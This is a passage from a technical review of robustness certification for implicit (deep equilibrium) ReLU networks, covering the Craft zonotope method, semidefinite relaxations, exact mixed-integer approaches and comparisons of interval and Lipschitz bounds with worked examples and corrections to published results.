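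| Further steps | Zonotope for z | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 + f | [0, 2] |
| 1 | 1 + e/2 − f/2 | [0, 2] |
| 2 | 1 + e/4 + f/4 | [1/2, 3/2] |
| 3 | 1 + 3e/8 − f/8 | [1/2, 3/2] |
| 4 | 1 + 5e/16 + f/16 | [5/8, 11/8] |
| Limit | 1 + e/3 | [2/3, 4/3] |

The coefficient of f, which represents our initial uncertainty about the state, halves at each step, while the input's coefficient converges to its true value. A box can't represent the cancellation between the input's two effects, so it would stay at [0, 2] at every step.

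The two claims require different things of the solver. Further steps only have to leave every solution unchanged. Any continuous solver that converges to the solution does this, since the limit of its iterates must be a point that it maps to itself. Forward-backward splitting does it for every step size α from 0 to 1, even if it would not converge. Each step takes a weighted average of a unit's value and its ReLU argument, then applies ReLU. If the unit is on at the solution, the value and the argument are equal, so the step changes nothing. If it is off, its value is 0 and its argument is not positive, so ReLU returns 0 again. Müller and colleagues can therefore change α at every step to get the tightest result. In the example, the forward-backward step is ReLU((1 − 3α/2)z + αu), so α = 2/3 removes the old state and gives the exact answer at once. A poor choice of α is still safe, but it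 may widen the set.

Peaceman-Rachford splitting carries an auxiliary variable for each unit. At the solution, if a unit is off, its auxiliary variable equals α times the unit's argument. Changing α partway through the iteration would make the stored set of auxiliary values wrong, so α has to stay fixed.

The theorem for the containment test requires convergence. The test would be valid without convergence if it compared consecutive sets, because the Brouwer argument for plain intervals also works for zonotopes, which are convex. But in practice Craft compares the current set with sets from several steps earlier, which makes convergence essential. For example, in the one-neuron network with u = 1, plain iteration alternates between 0 and 1, so the set {0} returns to itself after two steps but does not contain the solution, 1/3.

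### Keeping the sets small: the CH-Zonotope

An implicit network may need hundreds of solver steps, and each step can add an error term for every unit. With n hidden units, L steps then take on the order of L²n³ operations. Checking whether one zonotope contains another is even harder. Goubault and Putot show that a zonotope lies inside another with the same centre exactly when it extends no further in any direction, but there are infinitely many directions to check. *Optimal Zonotope Containment via Adaptive Gaussian Sampling* (2026) points out that containment is easy to check when the outer set is given as a list of inequalities. However, a zonotope can have far too many faces to list. Deciding containment exactly is co-NP-hard, so an efficient general algorithm is unlikely.

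Sadraddini and Tedrake proposed an approximate containment check in *Linear Encodings for Polytope Containment Problems* (2019). It never accepts a set that isn't contained, though it may reject one that is. Kulmburg, Schäfer and Althoff (2024), in *Approximability of the Containment Problem for Zonotopes and Ellipsotopes*, later proved why it is so accurate in practice. However, the check requires solving a linear program with a variable for every pair of error terms, one from each zonotope. Since each zonotope has at least n error terms, Müller and colleagues estimate that this takes about n⁶ operations in total, even under generous assumptions.

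Their alternative, the CH-Zonotope, adds a box to a zonotope:

z = a + Ge + diag(h)f.

The vector h contains one half-width per unit, and each error term in f affects only one unit. The outer set of a containment test must have a square, invertible G, so it can have at most 2n error terms. An affine map moves the box's error terms into G because they now affect several units. This leaves the box empty, and the ReLU step then puts its new error terms there.

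When G has too many columns, Craft merges them. It picks n new directions, the columns of an invertible matrix P, and writes each old column as a combination of them. The absolute coefficients for each new direction add up to its new length:

t = |P⁻¹G|1,  new G = P diag(t).

(The theorem as printed has the factors in the opposite order, which would scale the rows of P. Its proof scales the columns, as here.)

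Suppose two units have the error vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (3, 3), which describe a hexagon of area 28. Merging them along the coordinate axes gives a square of area 64. Merging them along (1, 1) and (1, −1) instead gives the error vectors (4, 4) and (1, −1), and the area is only 32. Each unit's limits widen a little, from ±4 to ±5, but the set keeps most of the correlation. Craft chooses its directions by principal component analysis, which finds those along which the old error vectors are longest overall. Kopetzki, Schürmann and Althoff (2017) proposed this choice in *Methods for Order Reduction of Zonotopes*. If the two short vectors had just come from a ReLU step, they would be in the box, and merging would not change them.

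Merging also discards the link to the input, which can loosen the bounds more than the added area suggests. In an example from Goubault and Putot, a program adds 1 to its input if the input is at least 0 and subtracts 1 otherwise, so the output minus the input is always between −1 and 1. A zonotope that keeps the input's error term gives this bound, but a strictly smaller zonotope without that term gives only [−3, 3].

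The containment check reuses the merging calculation. To test whether a′ + G′e′ + diag(h′)f′ lies inside a + Ge + diag(h)f, Craft expresses the inner error vectors in the outer directions and checks that none of the total lengths exceeds 1:

|G⁻¹G′|1 + |G⁻¹diag(d)|1 ≤ 1,  where d = max(0, |a′ − a| + h′ − h).

The vector d is the part of the inner box, plus any shift of the centre, that the outer box does not cover and the outer zonotope therefore must. The check takes one matrix inverse and a few matrix products, on the order of n³ operations if the number of error terms is a fixed multiple of n. Like Sadraddini and Tedrake's check, it may reject a set that does fit.

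Müller and colleagues measured the effect on a network with 40 hidden units. For 100 images, they took the inner set from Craft's first successful check and enlarged it until the linear program no longer accepted it. Their own check was on average only 1.8% less precise than the linear program and more than 10,000 times as fast. The speed matters because Craft needs hundreds of checks per image, and one linear program took over 500 seconds on average.

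### The two phases of Craft

Craft starts from the exact solution for the centre of the input box. In its first phase it takes Peaceman-Rachford steps, merging error terms before every third or fifth step, and checks whether the current set is contained in one of the ten most recently merged sets. Once a check succeeds, it stops merging and takes further steps, usually forward-backward steps, with α chosen by a line search. After each of these it computes a zonotope for the differences between the correct score and the others. It stops when all the differences are positive, or gives up after a fixed number of steps.

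Merging deliberately enlarges the set because the check might otherwise never succeed. The network z = ReLU(−z/2 + u) is an example. If the state's error terms are independent of the input's, a step without enlargement changes the state's radius from r to r/2 + 1/2. Starting from a single point gives radii of 0, 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and so on. These approach 1 from below, so each set is larger than the last and the check never succeeds. If we enlarge the set until its radius exceeds 1, the next step shrinks it.

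### A two-neuron classifier

Müller and colleagues illustrate the method with a network that has two inputs, no offsets and

W = [−4, −1; 1, −4],  U = [1, 1; −1, 1],  y = z₁ − z₂.

It assigns class 1 when y > 0. At the input (0.2, 0.5), the hidden state is about (0.1231, 0.0846) and y is about 0.0385. Plain iteration from zero alternates between (0.7, 0.3) and (0, 0) and never reaches this state, but forward-backward splitting with α = 0.1 converges to it. We want to know whether the class stays the same when each input may change by up to 0.05.

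Even when the first two steps are left out of the join, Kleene iteration gives an output interval that contains 0, so it cannot certify the class. The joined set has to cover the iterates as they move from around (0.102, 0.052) towards the solution. Craft iterates without joins and proves that y stays positive.

No box of hidden states can certify this input. Both units stay on throughout the input box, so we can solve the equation exactly and get y = (5x₁ − x₂)/13, which is at least 0.0154. But the minimum of z₁ and the maximum of z₂ are both 2.7/26, or about 0.1038, so even the exact box allows y = 0. The embedded network's box is wider, with z₁ ≥ 0.0981 and z₂ ≤ 0.1096, and gives only y ≥ −0.0115.

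We can finish the proof by hand, starting from the embedded network's box. One forward-backward step with α = 0.1 maps this box into itself, so the box passes the containment test. The same step with zonotopes gives a lower bound of 0.0035 on y, which already certifies the class. The next two steps raise the bound to 0.0105 and then 0.0136, approaching the exact value of 0.0154.

### Which parts do the work

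Müller and colleagues removed or changed components one at a time to see which ones matter. They used a monotone network with 87 hidden units and the first 100 test images of MNIST. With pixel changes of up to 0.05, attacks failed on 75 of these images, so no method could certify more than 75.

| Version of Craft | Images with containment | Images certified | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
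| Full version | 100 | 30 | 17.5 |
| Box only | 100 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Zonotope without the box part | 100 | 30 | 23.2 |
| Peaceman-Rachford steps only | 100 | 27 | 4.1 |
| Forward-backward steps only | 100 | 26 | 8.0 |
| ReLU slopes not optimised | 100 | 24 | 7.8 |
| No use of sets after the containment phase | 100 | 0 | 7.1 |
| No enlargement | 50 | 9 | 18.9 |

Tracking correlations and taking further steps are both necessary. Without further steps, the method accepts only sets that lie inside their predecessors, and Craft detects containment only while the sets are still loose. Boxes reach containment quickly but prove nothing, and on a network with 40 hidden units they diverged under forward-backward splitting. For small α, passing a box through this solver amounts to solving the embedded equations, which is not guaranteed to be reliable for a monotone network.

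The box part of the CH-Zonotope does not increase the number of images certified in this test, but far fewer values of α lead to containment without it. For some combinations of solver and network, Müller and colleagues found no such value.

The 26 images certified with forward-backward steps alone have no formal guarantee. Forward-backward splitting provably converges only for α below 0.0125, and Craft never detected containment in that range. Peaceman-Rachford splitting has no such limit on α, so Craft uses it for the first phase. The order can't be reversed, because a forward-backward phase doesn't produce the set of auxiliary variables that Peaceman-Rachford needs to start.

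Adjusting the ReLU slopes λ certifies the last six images. For images close to certification, Craft unrolls 40 solver steps and uses gradient descent to choose a separate λ for each unit at each step. This more than doubles the average running time.

### Larger input regions

When a network has few inputs, Craft can cover a large input region by splitting it into smaller boxes. Müller and colleagues did this for an aircraft collision-avoidance system that uses a network of 100 hidden units instead of a large lookup table. The inputs are the position and heading of an intruding aircraft relative to one's own, and the output is one of five recommendations. Craft certified a single recommendation per box over 82.8% of the relevant input region. Most of the uncertified area lies along the boundaries between recommendations, where no certificate is possible, but it also includes a small pocket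 surrounded by a certified "strong right".

### Limits of the method

Craft relies on the monotone condition to ensure that the solution is unique and that its solvers converge. The containment theorem would also cover networks with μ(W) < 1, for which damped iteration converges, but Müller and colleagues tested only monotone networks.

Even for a monotone network, Craft may fail to find any valid set. The solver can converge at each input without a set of states ever mapping into itself, even if the sets are computed exactly. The error terms added by ReLU can also accumulate faster than the solver shrinks them, and the containment check can fail to detect that one set contains another. Müller and colleagues found a valid set for every image they tried with Peaceman-Rachford splitting, but they chose α and the amount of enlargement for each network by a coarse manual search.

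Each merge loses precision, and the loss grows with the number of units. Exact volumes take a lot of computation, so Müller and colleagues measured them only for networks with two to four hidden units. In those networks, five solver steps after each merge roughly cancelled the added volume. For larger networks, they repeated Craft's sequence of steps using ordinary zonotopes, without merging or containment checks. The resulting bounds can't be used for certification, but comparing them with Craft's shows how much precision merging loses. For the images that Craft had failed to certify, the two sets of bounds were practically identical, and the ordinary zonotopes would not have certified any of them. Merging also cut the running time almost fivefold on the network with 40 hidden units. The remaining looseness must therefore come mainly from elsewhere, and the gain from optimising the ReLU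 slopes suggests that the source is the approximation of ReLU.

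## Bounds from semidefinite programming

Craft tracks a set of states through many solver steps, and its approximation of ReLU can loosen the set at each step. In *Semialgebraic Representation of Monotone Deep Equilibrium Models and Applications to Certification*, Chen, Lasserre and colleagues (2021) avoid these steps by describing the network's equilibrium directly with polynomial equations and inequalities. They relax these to a semidefinite program, which standard software can solve, and obtain the bound from its solution.

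### ReLU as polynomial constraints

For two numbers v and z, z = ReLU(v) holds exactly when

z ≥ 0,  z ≥ v,  z(z − v) = 0.

The equation leaves only z = 0 and z = v, and the inequalities pick the larger of the two. Putting Wz + Ux + b in place of v gives the whole network equation:

z ≥ 0,  z ≥ Wz + Ux + b,  zᵢ(z − Wz − Ux − b)ᵢ = 0 for every unit i.

An input box with centre x⁰ adds one quadratic inequality per coordinate, (xⱼ − x⁰ⱼ)² ≤ ε². In *Efficient Symbolic Reasoning for Neural-Network Verification*, Wang, Jha and Dvijotham (2023) see the main attraction of this formulation for implicit networks as its use of a variable z to represent the solution directly. Interval and zonotope methods have to find a fixed point among sets, which can be very loose.

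For the one-neuron network z = ReLU(−2z + u) with u in [1, 2], the constraints are

z ≥ 0,  3z ≥ u,  z(3z − u) = 0,  u² ≤ 3u − 2.

The last constraint is (u − 1)(u − 2) ≤ 0 multiplied out. The exact output limits are the smallest and largest z that satisfy all four constraints. Finding these limits is easy for one neuron but NP-hard in general.

### From products to a matrix

The only nonlinear terms are products of two variables. The relaxation gives each product a name of its own and arranges the names in a matrix:

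[1, u, z; u, P, Q; z, Q, R].

Here P stands for u², Q for uz and R for z². Every constraint is now linear: z ≥ 0, 3z ≥ u, 3R = Q and P ≤ 3u − 2. If P, Q and R are the true products, the matrix equals the column (1, u, z) times its own transpose. It therefore has rank 1 and is positive semidefinite, meaning it has no negative eigenvalues. The rank condition makes the problem hard, so we drop it and keep the requirement that the matrix be positive semidefinite. The result is a semidefinite program, which maximises a linear function of a positive semidefinite matrix subject to linear constraints. This is called Shor's relaxation.

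The bound is sound because every real input and its solution still give a permitted matrix, so dropping a condition can only raise the maximum. This holds even when the solution isn't unique. For example, z = ReLU(2z − 1) has two solutions, 0 and 1, and the relaxation returns the interval [0, 1], which contains both. Chen and colleagues work with monotone networks, where the condition on W also keeps the relaxed set bounded.

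For the one-neuron network, the relaxation gives the exact output range, 1/3 ≤ z ≤ 2/3. Positive semidefiniteness implies u² ≤ P, z² ≤ R and Q² ≤ PR. Combining u² ≤ P with P ≤ 3u − 2 gives 1 ≤ u ≤ 2, and therefore P ≤ 4. The lower bound z ≥ 1/3 follows from 3z ≥ u. Since Q = 3R, the inequality Q² ≤ PR gives R ≤ P/9, so z² ≤ R ≤ 4/9 and z ≤ 2/3.

Each such bound also has a proof in the form of an identity. For the upper limit,

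2/3 − z = (u − 3z)²/3 + 3(z − 2/3)² + (3u − 2 − u²)/3 + (3z − u) − 2z(3z − u).

The first two terms are squares, the next two are non-negative by the constraints, and the last is zero, so 2/3 − z cannot be negative. Solvers generally look for the best matrix and the best identity together.

### What pairwise products add

With n hidden units, the matrix has an entry for every product zᵢzⱼ, and these entries represent the correlations that a box discards. These correlations matter in the two-unit loop z₁ = ReLU(−z₂/2 + u), z₂ = ReLU(z₁), where the exact range of z₁ is [2/3, 4/3] but the embedded network gave [0, 2].

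Write Rᵢⱼ for the entry that replaces zᵢzⱼ and Q₁ for the one that replaces uz₁. The second unit's constraints are z₂ ≥ z₁ and R₂₂ = R₁₂, so R₁₂ is at least z₂² and therefore at least z₁². The first unit's equation is R₁₁ + R₁₂/2 = Q₁, and Q₁ is at most 2√R₁₁ because P ≤ 4. Together these give

R₁₁ − 2√R₁₁ + z₁²/2 ≤ 0.

If z₁ > 1, the left-hand side is smallest when R₁₁ = z₁², which gives 3z₁²/2 ≤ 2z₁, or z₁ ≤ 4/3. A similar calculation gives the lower limit 2/3, so the relaxation is exact here too.

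A linear program would miss this kind of relation. Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) explain in *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples* that, for feedforward networks, the linear program constrains each unit separately given the input, while the semidefinite program constrains the units jointly. El Ghaoui and colleagues had already proposed a linear program for implicit ReLU networks. It bounds the hidden state at least as tightly as their earlier method, and its solution gives a specific attack to try.

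The semidefinite relaxation can also give looser bounds than interval arithmetic. If the input of the one-neuron network lies in [−2, −1], the unit is always off and interval arithmetic gives the exact output, 0, but the relaxation allows z to reach 1/72. We can read the matrix as a table of average products for random u and z, so the constraints need to hold only on average. A random z that is sometimes negative can satisfy them and still have a positive average.

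Adding constraints implied by the existing ones can close such gaps. Since z ≥ 0 and u ≤ −1, the product z(−1 − u) is never negative, which becomes Q ≤ −z in the matrix. Then 3R = Q ≤ −z ≤ 0, so R and z are both 0. The extra constraint makes the relaxation exact without changing the original problem. Wang and colleagues note that equivalent quadratic descriptions of a network can have relaxations of different quality.

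We can tighten the bound systematically by including products of more variables. In the relaxation of order d, the matrix has a row for every product of up to d variables, and the multipliers in the identity may be polynomials instead of numbers. As d grows, the bound converges to the exact optimum under a condition slightly stronger than boundedness. Shor's relaxation is the case d = 1, the only one Chen and colleagues tested.

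### Three models

Chen and colleagues build three kinds of program from these constraints. The simplest, the robustness model, maximises the score of a wrong class minus the score of the correct one. If the relaxed maximum is negative for every wrong class, the input is certified. With ten classes, that takes nine programs per image. An output box would instead require maximising and minimising each score, which takes 20 programs.

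The ellipsoid model encloses all outputs at once, so each input box needs only one program. The program minimizes the volume of an ellipsoid ‖Qy + q‖ ≤ 1, where Q is now a positive definite matrix and q a vector, subject to an identity like the one above, which proves that no output lies outside. In the resulting output box, coordinate i lies within ‖(Q⁻¹)ᵢ‖ of −(Q⁻¹q)ᵢ, where (Q⁻¹)ᵢ is row i of the inverse.

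To tighten the ellipsoid, Chen and colleagues can add a constraint for each pair of units, based on the fact that all units share one activation function:

(zⱼ − zᵢ)(vⱼ − vᵢ) ≥ (zⱼ − zᵢ)²,

where vᵢ and vⱼ are the arguments of the two units. Coupling units in a similar way made some of the Lipschitz bounds in the literature unsound. Here it is valid, because it compares two points on the same curve at a single input and not the responses of two units to a change.

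Their third program, the Lipschitz model, returns a Lipschitz constant L for a chosen region of inputs. One large region can cover a whole test set, so a single program may be enough. The output box is then the output at the centre, plus or minus Lε. Applying Shor's relaxation only to the differences between two solutions gives a program whose dual is the condition of Revay and colleagues. The Lipschitz model also includes x and z themselves, so it can rule out some patterns of active units that never occur in the region.

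Chen and colleagues maximise the derivative of the network, C(I − DW)⁻¹DU, where D contains the slopes of the units. Writing out the derivative of z for 784 inputs and 87 units would take 68,208 unknowns. They avoid this by multiplying the network's derivative from the left by hᵀ, where h is a vector of output weights. They then need only the vector r = (I − WᵀD)⁻¹Cᵀh, which has one entry per unit, and the product Dr.

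One of the constraints added to the Lipschitz model is wrong as printed. It limits ‖r‖ to ‖C‖₂‖h‖, based on the false claim that the norm of an inverse matrix is the smallest singular value of the original. The norm is the reciprocal of that value. For a counterexample, take the monotone network with W = [0, 2; −2, 0], where an input x in [1, 2] feeds only the first unit, and let z₁ be the output. The second unit is off, so z₁ = x and the true constant is 1. But r is (h, 2h), which exceeds the limit unless h = 0, so the constrained problem has a maximum of 0. The limit (1 + ‖W‖₂/m)‖C‖₂‖h‖ would be valid. The published figures for the Lipschitz model therefore need recomputing before they count as certified. The other two models do not use this constraint.

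### Results on a network with 87 units

Chen and colleagues tested a monotone network with 87 hidden units and m = 20 on the first 100 test images of MNIST, using the commercial solver Mosek on a laptop.

| Model | Programs | Rows in the matrix | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | 9 per image | 872 | about 1,350 seconds per image |
| Ellipsoid | 1 per image | 872 | about 500 seconds per image |
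| Lipschitz | 1 for all images | 1,937 | about 1,500 seconds in total |

The next table shows how many images each model certified. The last column uses the Euclidean Lipschitz formula of Pabbaraju and colleagues, converted for boxes.

| Input region | Attack failed | Robustness | Ellipsoid | Lipschitz model | Lipschitz formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean distance up to 0.1 | 99 | 99 | 99 | 91 | 91 |
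| Each pixel up to 0.01 | 99 | 99 | 92 | 24 | 0 |
| Each pixel up to 0.05 | 82 | 24 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Each pixel up to 0.1 | 15 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the first two rows, the robustness model certified every image that survived the attack, so no method could have done better. At 0.05 it left 58 images undecided. With only 100 images, the 95% confidence interval for its 24% runs from 16% to 34%.

For Euclidean distances, the Lipschitz program took 1,757 seconds, lowered the Lipschitz constant only from 4.80 to 4.67, and certified no additional images. In the infinity norm, it lowered the constant from 824 to 109, mainly because the conversion from the Euclidean bound is so crude.

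Chen and colleagues conclude that monotone networks are much less robust to changes bounded separately in each pixel than to changes bounded in Euclidean norm. Part of that difference comes from the size of the regions. The per-pixel bounds form a box that contains the Euclidean ball of the same radius, and the box's corners are 28 times as far from the center as the ball's surface.

Further evidence for the approach comes from feedforward networks. Wang and colleagues trained a digit classifier with two hidden layers to resist adversarial attacks, without optimising it for any certification method. For image changes of up to 0.7 in Euclidean norm, their relaxation certified 177 of 200 images. A much faster method that combines Lipschitz and interval bounds certified none. For implicit networks, they only wrote out the program for a Lipschitz bound and did not run experiments.

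### How the programs grow

The matrix has 1 + p + n rows for p inputs and n hidden units, and its number of entries grows with the square of that sum. In the MNIST experiment, 784 of the 872 rows correspond to pixels. Chen and colleagues put Mosek's limit at fewer than 5,000 rows. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so the robustness model could have at most about 1,900 hidden units. The Lipschitz model has two rows per input, so the inputs alone would exceed the limit.

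Solving is already slow well below this limit. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, one program took an average of 102 seconds to solve for a feedforward network with 64 hidden units and 426 seconds for one with 192, and each image required solving nine programs.

Higher orders are even less practical. At order 2, the MNIST network would need a matrix with 380,628 rows. A limit of 5,000 rows allows at most 98 inputs and hidden units combined, so raising the order to tighten the bounds is practical only for very small networks, such as some controllers.

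Faster solvers exist for feedforward networks. In 2020, Dathathri and colleagues published a first-order method whose memory use grows only linearly with the number of units. The method passes gradients back through the layers, which in an implicit network requires solving another fixed-point equation each time. Chen and colleagues consider adapting it worthwhile but not straightforward. They also suggest exploiting the many zeros in the weight matrices of convolutional networks. Chen's web page for the paper lists Craft as the state of the art.

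### Exact methods

For feedforward networks, verifiers can remove the looseness of a relaxation by branch and bound. If the relaxed bound is too weak, the verifier picks a unit whose sign is uncertain and splits the problem into two cases, one with the unit on and one with it off. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) describes branch and bound as the state of the art, because solving an exact encoding of the whole network with a general solver does not scale. Recent work, such as *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026), concentrates on which unit to split first. Verifiers can instead split the input region, which *Towards Optimal Branching of Linear and Semidefinite Relaxations for Neural Network Robustness Certification* (2021) studies for both linear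 and semidefinite relaxations.

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published an exact or branch-and-bound verifier for implicit networks. *Certified Inference and Training for Deep Equilibrium Networks* (2026) addresses a different problem despite its title, because "inference" there means computing the solution for a given input rather than bounding the outputs over a box.

An exact method is still possible for networks with loops, because splitting a unit into cases adds only linear constraints: zᵢ = vᵢ and vᵢ ≥ 0 if it is on, and zᵢ = 0 and vᵢ ≤ 0 if it is off. In the one-neuron network with u in [−2, −1], the on case would require z = u/3, which is negative, so it has no solution. The off case gives z = 0, which removes the false upper limit of 1/72.

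A mixed-integer program covers all cases at once. Give each unit a variable sᵢ that is either 0 or 1, and let Mᵢ be a number that neither zᵢ nor −vᵢ can exceed, which any sound box for the hidden state supplies. Then

zᵢ ≥ 0,  zᵢ ≥ vᵢ,  zᵢ ≤ Mᵢsᵢ,  zᵢ ≤ vᵢ + Mᵢ(1 − sᵢ),

together with v = Wz + Ux + b, describes the network exactly. Maximising and minimising each output gives the exact output box, in a time that can grow exponentially with the number of units.

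Schwan, Jones and Kuhn (2022), in *Stability Verification of Neural Network Controllers using Mixed-Integer Programming*, come close to this. Their framework covers ReLU networks and also controllers that solve a quadratic program whose data depend on the input. A monotone ReLU network with a symmetric W is such a controller: its hidden state is the z ≥ 0 that minimises

½zᵀ(I − W)z − (Ux + b)ᵀz,

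because the optimality conditions of this problem are the three ReLU constraints. Their purpose is to prove that a controller keeps a system stable, but the same encoding would yield output bounds.

Another option is the hybrid zonotope, which extends an ordinary zonotope with error terms that can only be −1 or 1 and with linear equations between the terms. *Hybrid Zonotopes Exactly Represent ReLU Neural Networks* (2023) proves the result in its title for feedforward networks, and *Efficient Reachability Analysis for Convolutional Neural Networks Using Hybrid Zonotopes* (2025) applies hybrid zonotopes to convolutional networks. Because hybrid zonotopes allow linear equations, they could in principle also encode v = Wz + Ux + b for an implicit network. It is an open question how many hidden units any of these exact methods could handle in a network with loops.

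## How the bounds compare in tightness and running time

The embedded box is mathematically guaranteed to lie inside both the plain interval box and the box from the infinity-norm sensitivity formula. Other comparisons between the methods depend on the network, and the published tests cover only a few networks.

### Why embedded bounds are never looser than plain intervals

Davydov and colleagues prove that if ρ(|W|) < 1, the embedded limits on every output are at least as tight as those from the plain interval equations.

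The two sets of equations differ only for units whose self-weight wᵢᵢ is negative. For such a unit, the embedded equation raises the argument for the lower limit by |wᵢᵢ|(z̄ᵢ − z̲ᵢ) and lowers the argument for the upper limit by the same amount.

The embedded solution lies inside the plain interval box. When the damped embedded iteration starts at the plain interval solution, its first step never lowers the lower limits or raises the upper ones. For the permitted step sizes, a narrower box never leads to a wider one at the next step, so the box keeps shrinking or stays the same as the iteration converges to the embedded solution.

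The printed proof uses a step size of 1, which the convergence theorem in the same paper does not allow for networks with self-inhibition. Starting from the plain solution and damping the steps, as above, repairs the proof. The repaired proof also covers more networks, because it needs ρ(|W|) < 1 only to guarantee that the plain equations have an ordered solution. If μ(W) < 1 and such a solution exists, the embedded box lies inside the plain one even if ρ(|W|) ≥ 1. For example, the one-neuron network z = ReLU(−2z + u) has the embedded box [1/3, 2/3] inside the plain box [0, 2].

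For ReLU networks, the two boxes of hidden states coincide exactly when every self-inhibiting unit has an interval of zero width in the plain solution, for example because the unit is off for the whole input box. If a self-inhibiting unit has different lower and upper limits in the plain solution, its upper limit is positive, so ReLU passes on any reduction in the argument and the embedded equation gives a strictly smaller upper limit. The boxes are always equal if no unit inhibits itself, as in a feedforward network.

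The difference can be large. Take a single unit with self-weight −w, where w is between 0 and 1, and an input interval narrow enough that both plain limits stay positive. The plain interval is then wider than the embedded one by a factor of

(1 + w)/(1 − w).

This is 5/3 for w = 1/4, 3 for w = 1/2 and 19 for w = 0.9.

### Why they are never looser than the infinity-norm formula

A similar argument applies to the infinity-norm sensitivity bound. Let mᵢ be the larger distance from unit i's value at the centre of the input box to either of its embedded limits, and let r again contain the input radii. At the unit where mᵢ/ηᵢ is largest, the slope restriction gives

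mᵢ ≤ wᵢᵢmᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ |wᵢⱼ|mⱼ + (|U|r)ᵢ ≤ μ(W)mᵢ + (|U|r)ᵢ.

This same inequality produced the sensitivity bound, so the embedded limits can never lie outside that bound. The embedded network therefore certifies every image that the infinity-norm formula certifies.

No such result covers the remaining methods. Both the zonotope approximation and the basic semidefinite relaxation can be looser than an interval at a single ReLU unit. A small example shows that Euclidean sensitivity bounds can be tighter than the embedded box.

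### A network with two neurons

Jafarpour and colleagues compare three methods on a ReLU network with two inputs and two hidden units, whose values are also the outputs. In the notation used so far,

W = [−1/4, −1/4; 3/4, −1/4],  U = [1/2, 1; 1, 1/2],

with x₁ in [0, 1/3], x₂ in [1, 2] and no offsets. Both units inhibit themselves. The first excites the second, which inhibits the first. The spectral radius of |W| is about 0.68 and μ(W) is 1/2 with equal weights, so every method in the table below applies.

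Both units are on throughout the input box, so we can solve the equation directly:

z₁ = (3x₁ + 9x₂)/14,  z₂ = (13x₁ + 11x₂)/14.

Each unit increases with both inputs, so the exact limits occur at the corners (0, 1) and (1/3, 2). At the centre of the input box, the hidden state is (1, 4/3).

| Method | Limits on z₁ | Limits on z₂ | Area relative to the exact box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | [0.643, 1.357] | [0.786, 1.881] | 1 |
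| Condition of Revay and colleagues, one constant per output | [0.529, 1.471] | [0.692, 1.975] | 1.5 |
| Embedded network | [0.394, 1.606] | [0.636, 2.030] | 2.2 |
| Euclidean product, ‖C‖₂‖U‖₂/m | [0.209, 1.791] | [0.543, 2.124] | 3.2 |
| Plain interval equations | [0, 2.167] | [0, 2.958] | 8.2 |
| Infinity-norm formula | [−0.500, 2.500] | [−0.167, 2.833] | 11.5 |
| Componentwise bound of El Ghaoui and colleagues | [−0.444, 2.444] | [−0.667, 3.333] | 14.8 |

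Cutting off the negative values, which ReLU cannot produce, would reduce the last two areas to 9.1 and 10.4. Neither the plain interval box nor the infinity-norm box contains the other, since the infinity-norm formula gives a smaller upper limit for z₂.

The embedded box is too wide because of the loop between the two units. The lower limit of z₁ is computed with z₂ at its upper limit of 2.030, but z₂ is actually at its minimum of 0.786 when z₁ is at its minimum of 0.643.

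We can see how much each method loses by comparing the radii of the boxes. The input radii are r = (1/6, 1/2). As long as both units stay on, the exact output radii are |(I − W)⁻¹U|r, or about (0.357, 0.548). The embedded radii are K⁻¹|U|r, where

K = [5/4, −1/4; −3/4, 5/4]

has the entries 1 − wᵢᵢ on its diagonal and −|wᵢⱼ| elsewhere. They come to (0.606, 0.697). The componentwise bound also replaces the self-weights by their absolute values, which turns the diagonal entries into 3/4 and gives radii of (1.444, 2). The plain interval box would have these radii too if ReLU did not cut off its lower limits at zero.

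The condition of Revay and colleagues gives a tighter box than the embedded network because it keeps the signs of the weights in the loop. Applied to each output separately, it gives Euclidean Lipschitz constants of 0.894 for z₁ and 1.217 for z₂. The corners of the input box are 0.527 from its centre, and multiplying this distance by the constants gives radii of 0.471 and 0.641.

This result probably doesn't carry over to images, because the distance from the centre of the box to its corners grows with the number of inputs. For controllers with only a few measurements, a Euclidean bound may well be the better choice.

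Zonotopes can give the exact box for this network. The embedded limits are all positive, which proves that both units are on for every input, so the ReLU step loses no precision. Further solver steps starting from this box converge to the exact set of hidden states, a parallelogram. A semidefinite program is also exact if we add the constraint that each unit equals its argument. We therefore can't learn much from this example about how the two methods compare on realistic networks, where both lose precision mainly at units that may be on or off.

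### An error in the published comparison

The embedded box in the table matches the one that Jafarpour and colleagues publish, but the plain interval box does not. They give it as [0.034, 1.727] for z₁ and [0, 2.103] for z₂, and these numbers do not satisfy the plain interval equations. With lower limits of 0.034 and 0, the equation for the upper limit of z₁ gives

−0.034/4 − 0/4 + 13/6 ≈ 2.158,

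not 1.727.

All four published numbers can be reproduced by counting each negative self-weight twice in the equations, once multiplied by the unit's lower limit and once by its upper limit. The code probably did this. The published box contains the exact box, but this calculation is not sound in general. For the one-neuron network with the input fixed at u = 1, it would solve z = ReLU(−4z + 1) and return 1/5, but the true value is 1/3.

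The error makes plain intervals look tighter than they are. The published box has 4.5 times the area of the exact box, but the correct one has 8.2 times its area. Fixing the error doesn't change the comparison's conclusion that the embedded bounds are tighter.

### One hundred neurons on MNIST

Jafarpour and colleagues also ran the three methods on a digit classifier with 100 hidden units. They trained it for 15 epochs under the constraint μ(W) ≤ 0, without using any of the interval bounds. For a fixed radius, they measured how long each method took on all 10,000 test images, averaged over ten trials.

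| Method | Seconds for 10,000 images | Milliseconds per image |
|---|---|---|
| Infinity-norm Lipschitz bound | 2.25 | 0.2 |
| Plain interval equations | 218.1 | 21.8 |
| Embedded network, comparing output boxes | 9.1 | 0.9 |
| Embedded network, bounding the margins directly | 11.3 | 1.1 |

The embedded network certified more images than the Lipschitz bound, and bounding the margins directly certified more still. The order could not have been reversed, since each of these methods certifies every image that the previous one does. The experiment shows that the gains are noticeable on a trained network and require only about a millisecond more per image.

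Plain intervals certified no images at any radius and took 24 times as long as the embedded equations. One step takes about the same amount of computation in either method, so the extra time must come mainly from additional steps. This suggests that the plain interval iteration often failed to converge and ran until it reached a cutoff.

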